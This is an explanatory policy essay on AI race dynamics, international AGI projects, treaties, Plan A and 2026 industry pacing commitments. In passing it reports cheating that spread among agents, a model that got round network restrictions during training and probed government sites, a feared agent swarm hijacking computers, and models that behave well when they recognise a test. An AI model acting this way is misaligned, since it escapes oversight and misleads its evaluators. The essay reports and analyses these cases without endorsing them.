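Not all supporters of variety want private companies to provide it. Guerreschi's *Building a democratic global governance of AI* reports that Bengio has proposed a decentralised network of laboratories involving several countries. AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* reports that Yann LeCun, a critic of closed AI development, advises Project Tapestry, in which institutions from Switzerland, India, Singapore and elsewhere hope to build frontier AI together.

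### How good would the checks have to be?

The 5 percent example gives a rough estimate of how well these safeguards must work. Suppose nobody can stop a lone developer's errors, but several developers can catch some of one another's before they cause a disaster. Two developers would be as safe as one if they caught about half of each other's fatal errors. Five would have to catch 80 percent, and ten 90 percent. The required share is lower if a developer without rivals would become careless, and higher if competition makes everyone hurry.

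Checks work best when their failures are independent. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety techniques, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, where a disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 10 percent, the same as with only one technique.

When developers' systems share flaws, there are fewer separate ways for the developers to cause a disaster, but it is also less likely that one developer's system will catch another's error. Someone who argues for several developers because their designs vary is therefore also accepting more kinds of mistake. The argument holds only if the systems catch enough of each other's errors to compensate.

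Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe against seven general ways such techniques can fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. For example, several might fail if developers were unwilling to accept the loss of performance that safety requires, and developers are more likely to be unwilling in a race. The comparison was theoretical and covered techniques rather than companies. But companies that train their models in similar ways, or on one another's outputs, may well share flaws too. An AI that monitors other systems might even copy their bad behavior, as agents seemed to copy one another's when cheating spread among them in July.

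### Fast attacks and harms without a culprit

Even an alert and independent checker may be too late. If an errant system released an engineered disease, nine well-behaved systems could help develop a vaccine, but the disease would already be spreading. Hadshar and Davidson say that the easier AI makes attack compared with defence, the more important it is to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. A single project would give thieves fewer security systems to break into, but it would also be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks.

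Interactions among many systems could cause harm even if each system did roughly what its owner wanted. On May 6, 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent. Prices then recovered most of the loss, and the whole episode took roughly half an hour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a slower example, in which healthy competition between companies did not prevent the spread of recommendation algorithms and addictive content that harm individuals and society.

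Polborn cites a more extreme possibility from a 2023 model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. In their model, AI systems that steer production towards machines have an evolutionary advantage over those that do not. Unless the systems are perfectly transparent, market competition does not correct this, and the only stable outcome is catastrophic for what people can consume. A rival could not fix the problem by catching a developer at fault, because no single developer would have caused it.

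### One international project

Some people would end the race by merging the competitors. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed plan. It uses Intelsat as its model, an organisation that several governments founded in the 1960s to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

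The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders. Countries that stopped training frontier models would receive shares in the project and cheap but restricted access to its AI.

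The main attraction of a single project is that, with no close rival, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage. According to the plan, even a pause of a few months would be valuable. But the project would first fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so AGI might arrive sooner. Speeding up AGI this way makes sense only if the project later uses its lead to be careful. Hadshar and Davidson warn that a project created to beat China might find it politically harder to stop.

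The merger would end the race only among those who joined. China could join but would not be a founder. If it stayed out, two large projects would probably remain, and two is the most dangerous number in Polborn's earlier model. Hadshar and Davidson also expect that a merger in the West would lead China to speed up and try harder to steal the project's AI models.

If every serious competitor did join, the project's own mistakes would become the main danger. Companies might still adapt its models and compete to sell them, but all their products could inherit the same flaw. There would be no rival of similar ability to find the flaw or help contain the system. The project would therefore need independent evaluators with deep access, and perhaps AI checkers that a separate team built differently.

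A single project would also need protection from its own leaders. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government after a large enough intelligence explosion. To stop the United States from seizing control, the Intelsat plan would divide the encrypted model weights among the nine founders and give all their leaders access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use a switch alone, the most pessimistic of them would decide when to stop. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. It could cause needless shutdowns, but those would do far less harm than an irreversible mistake.

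Developers could also stay separate and accept common limits. In July 2026 Altman proposed an international body that would oversee the laboratories and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In Gan's example, a common rule achieves almost all of the reduction in risk without a merger. Several developers would remain to check one another, and no single project would control the technology. But the rule would have to bind every developer, because when only one in the model adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway.

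## Does the argument favour cooperating or getting there first?

Someone can believe that AI competition will have one winner whose mistakes will harm everyone, and still want to race. If everyone's safety depends on how careful the winner is, it seems vital that the most careful developer wins. People who draw this conclusion usually think their own company or country is the most careful developer.

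### The case for a careful winner

Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this case in June 2024, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he predicted that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over those without it, and argued that the United States therefore had to get there before China. He also thought a long lead would make America's own AI safer. If the country were only one or two months ahead, it would have to rush through the most dangerous stage, but with a lead of a year or two it could use some of that time to work on safety.

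American politicians have repeated the first half of this argument more often than the second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount that a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and that the government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" to win the race. When heads of AI companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump stressed competition with China, according to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026).

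Some current defenders want to slow down and stay ahead at the same time. Amodei has called for pacing, but in an essay of November 30, 2026 he wrote that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want the United States to extend its lead over China. They expect a longer lead to give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. They also say that policies should not disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.

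The difficulty is that several competitors can each believe they are the most careful, when at most one of them can be right. In *Plan A*, a proposal for a slower path to superintelligence, the AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and continue because each thinks he is the lesser evil.

### A test with numbers

Suppose a careful developer would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it won, and its rival a 40 percent chance. At their present pace, the careful developer has a 30 percent chance of winning. The total risk of disaster is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40%, or 31 percent. By racing, the careful developer could double its chance of winning, but one or both developers might then take less care.

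| What happens | Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk | Chance that the careful developer is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 10% | 40% | 30% | 31% |
| The careful developer races without taking less care | 10% | 40% | 60% | 22% |
| It races and takes slightly less care | 15% | 40% | 60% | 25% |
| It races, and both take much less care | 25% | 50% | 60% | 35% |

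Whether the careful-winner argument holds therefore depends on how much racing raises each side's risk. If racing adds the same amount to both developers' risks, it makes the world safer only when it adds less than nine percentage points. That limit is the 30-point gain in the chance of winning multiplied by the 30-point difference between the developers' risks. If the rival's risk were 15 percent instead of 40, the limit would be only 1.5 points. A developer that exaggerates its rival's recklessness can therefore easily conclude that racing makes the world safer when it does the opposite.

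The rival might also speed up in response. If that restored the original odds, the total risk would be 32.5 percent in the third row and 42.5 percent in the fourth, both higher than if nobody had raced.

Nobody has measured how much danger racing adds, but haste can spread from one developer to another. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

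The table also leaves out cooperation. Suppose an agreement would lower the rival's risk to 10 percent, making the total risk 10 percent, and a failed attempt would leave the total at 31 percent. Seeking an agreement is then better than even the race with a 25 percent total risk if the chance of success is above 29 percent. If failed talks would halve the careful developer's chance of being first, the required chance of success rises to 41 percent.

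### Can a developer spend its lead on safety?

A developer might avoid much of this danger by racing while AI is still fairly safe and slowing down later. To do so, it would need a long enough lead and the will to give it up.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. Even the nine-month lead that tighter chip rules might produce would cover only a quarter of a three-year safety programme. The AI Futures Project also expects that the leader would not slow down by itself.

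Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop. A test that reveals a dangerous model achieves little if competition forces the company to use the model anyway. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next replaces it. And some protections, such as new laws or an agreement that prevents war, depend on political processes that AI can speed up only so much.

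People who favour racing can answer that advanced AI would do most of the safety research itself, and their opponents partly agree. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, suggests that solving alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed, and that large numbers of capable AI agents could do it far sooner. That is a reason to build AI capable enough to help, but it doesn't justify rushing to build more capable AI before the research is finished.

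### Why winning could be a trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the beliefs behind the race for the sake of argument, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that on these assumptions a state would have to escape three dangers to benefit from winning.

War could come before anyone won. If the United States were about to build a system that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have reason to attack the data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the conflict limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger, none of them reassuring:

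- China might not understand what was at stake. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
- The project might stay secret. This is unlikely, because it would need enormous data centres, and even the Manhattan Project had spies.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of a system more powerful than its army. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and could use it to stage a coup, for example. A US project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end American democracy, especially if officials built the system quickly and in secret.

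Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low score because winning that way is so dangerous. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 9, because the state expected to survive all three dangers, it should hold back only if it thought the other was more than 50 percent likely to do so.

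A rational state could race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will choose the 10 percent risk. An agreement would have to bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent to change that choice.

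The argument is strongest against people who are certain that winning would bring a decisive advantage, though that advantage is itself doubtful. It shows that they have underestimated the risks of racing, but not that every government would decide against it. A leader who trusted his own engineers and did not mind ruling alone might not see racing as a trap.

### Can anyone enforce a treaty?

There is no world government to compel a great power to keep an agreement on AI, and arms-control treaties have broken down before. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026.

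A secret winner would be an even harder problem. When a country breaks an ordinary arms treaty, other countries can impose sanctions or build weapons of their own. But if a country secretly built a superintelligence that gave it a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could punish it afterwards, so inspectors would have to discover the project before it succeeded.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research towards superintelligence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also supports a treaty but acknowledges that inspectors could struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. He considers penalties ranging from sanctions to destroying a violator's infrastructure.

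Katzke and Futerman think enforcement could be much milder. In an assurance game, inspections only need to keep each state's suspicion of the other low. They cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove a country is complying, but not so much that they expose its defences. This is easiest when military technology looks different from civilian technology and is not yet part of everyday life. Katzke and Futerman believe a superintelligence project would meet both conditions.

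This was harder to believe by the end of 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence were training their most advanced models as successors to ordinary commercial products. The size of the data centres still helps inspectors, but Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient training methods, or spreading training over many small sites, would make cheating harder to detect.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

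In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described an alternative to both racing and trust, called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and moving to strikes on data centres if necessary. Since every state would expect this, none would try. This policy would use the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman describe in their trap as a deterrent.

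To keep the threat from causing a war by accident, states would put data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happened inside them and tell one another in advance how they would escalate.

The main criticism is that sabotage could lead to war anyway. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls the arrangement a deeply uneasy balance and prefers a treaty that would restrict AI only when models came close to posing a global threat. Deterrence also lacks a threshold as clear as the use of a nuclear weapon. Envisioning's *Mutually Assured Compute* notes that people disagree about what counts as superintelligence and that developers could reach it through many small improvements.

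A state would therefore have to guess when to sabotage a rival's project. Suppose it fears war and subjection equally, and thinks sabotage would stop the project but carry a 10 percent chance of war. It should act once it thinks the chance that the project will lead to its subjection is above 10 percent. But two analysts looking at the same satellite pictures might estimate that chance at 5 percent and 20 percent. A state could start a needless war by overestimating the risk, or act too late by underestimating it. The threat of sabotage would also not prevent an errant system from emerging from work that everyone considered tolerable.

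### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for cooperation on July 9, 2026. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They recommend delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and present the plan as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the text, explains how it would work:

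1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres. The authors expect them to find about 98.5 percent.
3. They move the chips to data centres that each side's inspectors can audit.
4. They set a common limit on AI capabilities and raise it together.
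5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the best human experts, and use it under close guard to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Companies would publish their research methods but keep their model weights secret. Dozens of them could then catch up with the leaders, and no company would gain much from a discovery that its rivals could copy at once. But a secret project could copy such discoveries too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that about 38 percent of progress would leak in a usable form under full openness, compared with 7 percent under the strictest secrecy.

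Chips would also pile up during a long slowdown, so a renewed race could go much faster than the one before the deal. The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where neither could defend them from the other. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to stop the other from seizing them, and both would return to roughly the computing power they had before.

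The authors do not expect the deal to be stable. One of them puts the chance that it would break down or seriously degrade within ten years at about 50 percent, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk of a secret project overtaking it at around 20 percent. The same essay gives a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50 percent with a crude limit on computing power and 20 percent with no slowdown. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic, and in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under Plan A. These are personal judgements, and the gap between them shows how uncertain the outcome is.

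Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. China, which is behind, would gain from an enforced tie, but the United States would be giving up a lead. Kokotajlo answers that a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on its owner or make a president into a dictator, whereas superintelligence could do both. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union planned a war together in the 1940s while the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project.

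Other critics feared a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules resemble those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. The comparison is fair for registration and inspections. But the chips would eventually carry software that let either government halt them, whereas no foreign government can close an American pharmacy.

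Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, below the 29 percent needed in the worked example. But their estimate includes futures in which nobody seriously tries, so the odds should be better for a government that does. Lifland would have the United States pause its AI research first, to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. So even a strong supporter of cooperation would fall back on the careful-winner argument if an agreement failed.

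### What delay would cost

Slowing AI could delay cures and reduce growth. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan warn that slowing progress "should not be taken lightly" because AI could bring new treatments and abundant robotic labour, though they still favour preparing for a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten says that blocking technology has historically been one of the worst possible bets and has led to preventable poverty and death. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would also continue while the world waited for AI that might reduce them.

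Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 62 million deaths that occur each year. A one-year delay would then lead to about six million deaths, but in a world of some 8.2 billion people it would save more lives than that if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death, the reduction needed would be only about 0.75 points. On that assumption, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 7.5 points, which many people who doubt that AI could kill everyone would find implausible. The case for delay would be stronger if future generations were counted, and weaker if the likely disaster were much smaller than extinction.

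People could keep using existing AI models during a delay, so it would not postpone all the benefits of AI. Semafor argues that current abilities could drive years of innovation even if frontier development stopped. In the Plan A story, economic output grows by about 85 percent a year in the early 2030s, despite the slowdown.

A delay that did not make AI safer would cause deaths without any benefit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position, and prefers adjusting the speed of development as security and resilience improve. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes how a badly run pause could use up the public's willingness to slow down and the leader's advantage over its rivals while factories kept making chips. Developers would then resume with more computing power than before and no better idea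 of how to control what they built.

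## Have AI developers managed to cooperate?

Researchers at OpenAI studied what would help AI companies to cooperate several years before the companies seriously tried. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, defined cooperation as developing AI responsibly on the understanding that others will do likewise. They named five factors that make it more likely:

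- High trust: developers have confidence in one another.
- Shared upside: everyone gains a lot if they all cooperate.
- Low exposure: a developer that cooperates loses little if its rivals do not.
- Low advantage: a developer gains little by racing while the others hold back.
- Shared downside: everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

A shared catastrophe supplies only the fifth factor.

Askell and colleagues described a race that need not have a finishing line. Companies that only want to stay ahead of one another also have a reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small. The researchers proposed remedies including joint safety research and more outside oversight of development, and companies attempted versions of both in 2026.

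### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusually direct promise to cooperate. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions, so it committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

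A company that kept this promise would stop racing at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to success. The trigger is also hard to apply to a close race. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could reasonably deny that Anthropic would get there first.

OpenAI left the promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is much weaker than the promise, since both companies could then keep competing. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in mid-2026, so it had not openly withdrawn the promise. However, it has never announced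 that a rival met the condition.

### From a petition to a White House accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wanted the option of a slowdown but did not call for one to begin. They explained that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

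One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge, meaning that everyone would know that coordination might be needed and know that the others knew it too. This matters in an assurance game, where players who are willing to cooperate may race only because they doubt that others will. But the employees signed as individuals, so rival companies learned little about what the signatories' employers would do.

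Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun to slow down unilaterally. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

On September 12, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down, in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
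2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. By 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else, but the other two steps were only proposals.

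Altman pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk responded, "Dario is right", according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Hassabis also backed the call, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Of the three, only Altman made a specific promise.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), each company could look for dangerous behaviour in the other's commercial models but could not keep the other's data. The agreement would cover only models already on sale, and the companies had not completed it when the talks became public in late September.

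OpenAI paused work again that month, after one of its models got around the network restrictions during training. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, and the company expected to need more pauses (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

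On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to four layers of protection, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

1. Controls that monitor each model's abilities and behaviour and keep it from hacking other systems.
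2. An internal team that checks those controls.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. A committee of the company's board that oversees the other three layers.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it includes no penalties. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) points out that the signatories left open who would choose the auditors and what standards they would use. The accord also doesn't limit the speed of development, so companies could comply with it and still race each other.

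### Two proposals on one day

Anthropic and OpenAI both published longer-term plans on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. Pacing would let the authorities block a model that crossed a capability threshold if its safety had not improved enough.

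Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a more capable model would have to study it for 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, with an exemption for safety work.

The length of the wait matters most if AI becomes very good at AI research. If each model could build its successor in a week, a developer could get through about 17 generations in a year with a 14-day wait, but fewer than four with a 90-day wait. Older models could keep doing research during the wait, but it would go more slowly than if each new model could start at once.

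Anthropic also delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei attributed the delay to work on security and alignment rather than to any incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling six weeks "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

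Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise those limits as safeguards improve. The first limit would depend on whether people could still reliably monitor what a model was doing. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future, and that they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

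They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of four is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the figures come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

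The two plans differ mainly over who decides. OpenAI's depends on an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei wants the law to bind them all.

| Step | Who made a commitment | To what | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 Charter | OpenAI | Stop competing with a safer project close to AGI, and assist it | OpenAI | Reputation |
| July statement | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None |
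| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Give outsiders access similar to an employee's | The evaluators | Public criticism |
| September pause | OpenAI | Stop work on its most capable models until it had fixed and tested its controls | OpenAI | Reputation |
| White House accord | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits | Internal teams, board committees and auditors yet to be chosen | No formal penalty |
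| Six-week delay | Anthropic | Start pre-training no earlier than January | Anthropic, and perhaps its evaluators | Reputation |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for two weeks | Anthropic, and perhaps its evaluators | Reputation |
| Limits on superintelligence | Nobody, until developers agree | Prove that safeguards are good enough before crossing each threshold | Undecided | Undecided |

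### What can embedded evaluators verify?

Evaluators inside a company could make many of these promises easier to believe. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

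With that access, evaluators could plausibly check whether a training run started in November or January, or whether a new model was doing forbidden research during its 14-day wait. They could also compare a company's public account of an incident with its internal records, whereas an outsider with access only to finished products could do none of these things.

It is much harder to tell whether a model is safe. A model might behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how an assessment can fail in this way. Evaluators also have a great deal to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier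 AI lab" and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

The evaluators' independence is limited too, because the companies choose them. Reuters had reported earlier in October that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open. Evaluators can publicise a broken promise but cannot stop the training.

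OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is the closest thing they have to a common inspector. But Anthropic keeps its METR team separate even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. Evaluators under such rules could publicly confirm that each company had kept an agreement without giving either the details of the other's progress, but nobody has yet set up an agreement on pace for them to verify.

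### Why slowing down together is harder than slowing down alone

American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict their output, since customers would get less and pay more. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reported that a company may slow down by itself, but that lawyers have warned that a coordinated slowdown by the leading laboratories could break the law. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind, which a coordinated slowdown would avoid.

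Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need one. The two positions are compatible. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks seemed to concern safety work rather than a wider agreement to slow or halt development.

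Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that lawmakers added to the annual defence bill. It would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. That could help them learn from one another's accidents, but it would not cover a promise to train less. A law like the one Amodei wants would avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with its rivals.

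Hidden progress is another obstacle. A company that stops on its own cannot know whether its rivals have stopped too, as OpenAI argued in its November proposal. OpenAI's promise to publish perplexity figures would help a little, but a rival could doubt the figures or suspect that OpenAI had a better model it had not measured.

Companies that have not promised to slow down could also take business from those that have. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. The releases do not prove that Google sped up when others paused, because it may have trained the models earlier. But Google had signed the White House accord, which did not require it to wait.

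None of the companies' commitments cover China. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he would protect the lead with tighter chip controls and supports three bills to do so. Chip controls give American companies more time to be careful, but they could also make China less willing to join the global coordination that is Amodei's third step.

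In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, and the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither country agreed to develop AI more slowly.

### The White House and Congress

Trump rejected a slowdown soon after meeting Xi. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that he predicted a winner and a loser at the signing, with "probably" no second place. He thus accepts the winner-takes-all premise and dismisses the danger of a shared catastrophe, a combination that favours racing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up his terms for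 the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Congress has been more willing to consider rules but had passed none of the main proposals by early December. In September, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would have independent evaluators test new models. OpenAI was also open to a Senate plan by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would let the commerce secretary have models tested before release.

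The Senate plan would also require developers of advanced models to adopt safeguards, Asianet Newsable reported. As described in September, both proposals concerned testing and safeguards rather than the pace of development. A test required only before release could miss a model that a developer keeps for its own research. Amodei's waiting period is meant to cover such models.

### Is it regulatory capture?

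Regulatory capture means that companies gain control of the rules that should restrain them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, similarly argued that the leading laboratories could use stricter safety rules to preserve their lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, added that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control the kill switch.

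Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied to Sacks that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Many of their safety worries predate Anthropic. But sincerity only partly answers Sacks, since people can honestly believe in a rule that also makes them richer.

The details of the proposals are better evidence. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and thinks that obeying the law should not shield a company that carelessly causes harm. He also wants officials to be able to block training, which would affect Anthropic before it affected a smaller company. A company trying to protect itself would probably ask instead for one weak federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

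Other parts of his plan fit the accusation better. In his September essay, he expected coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leaders stay in front. A new competitor that reached the frontier would also have to pay for audits and evaluators, which an established company could afford more easily.

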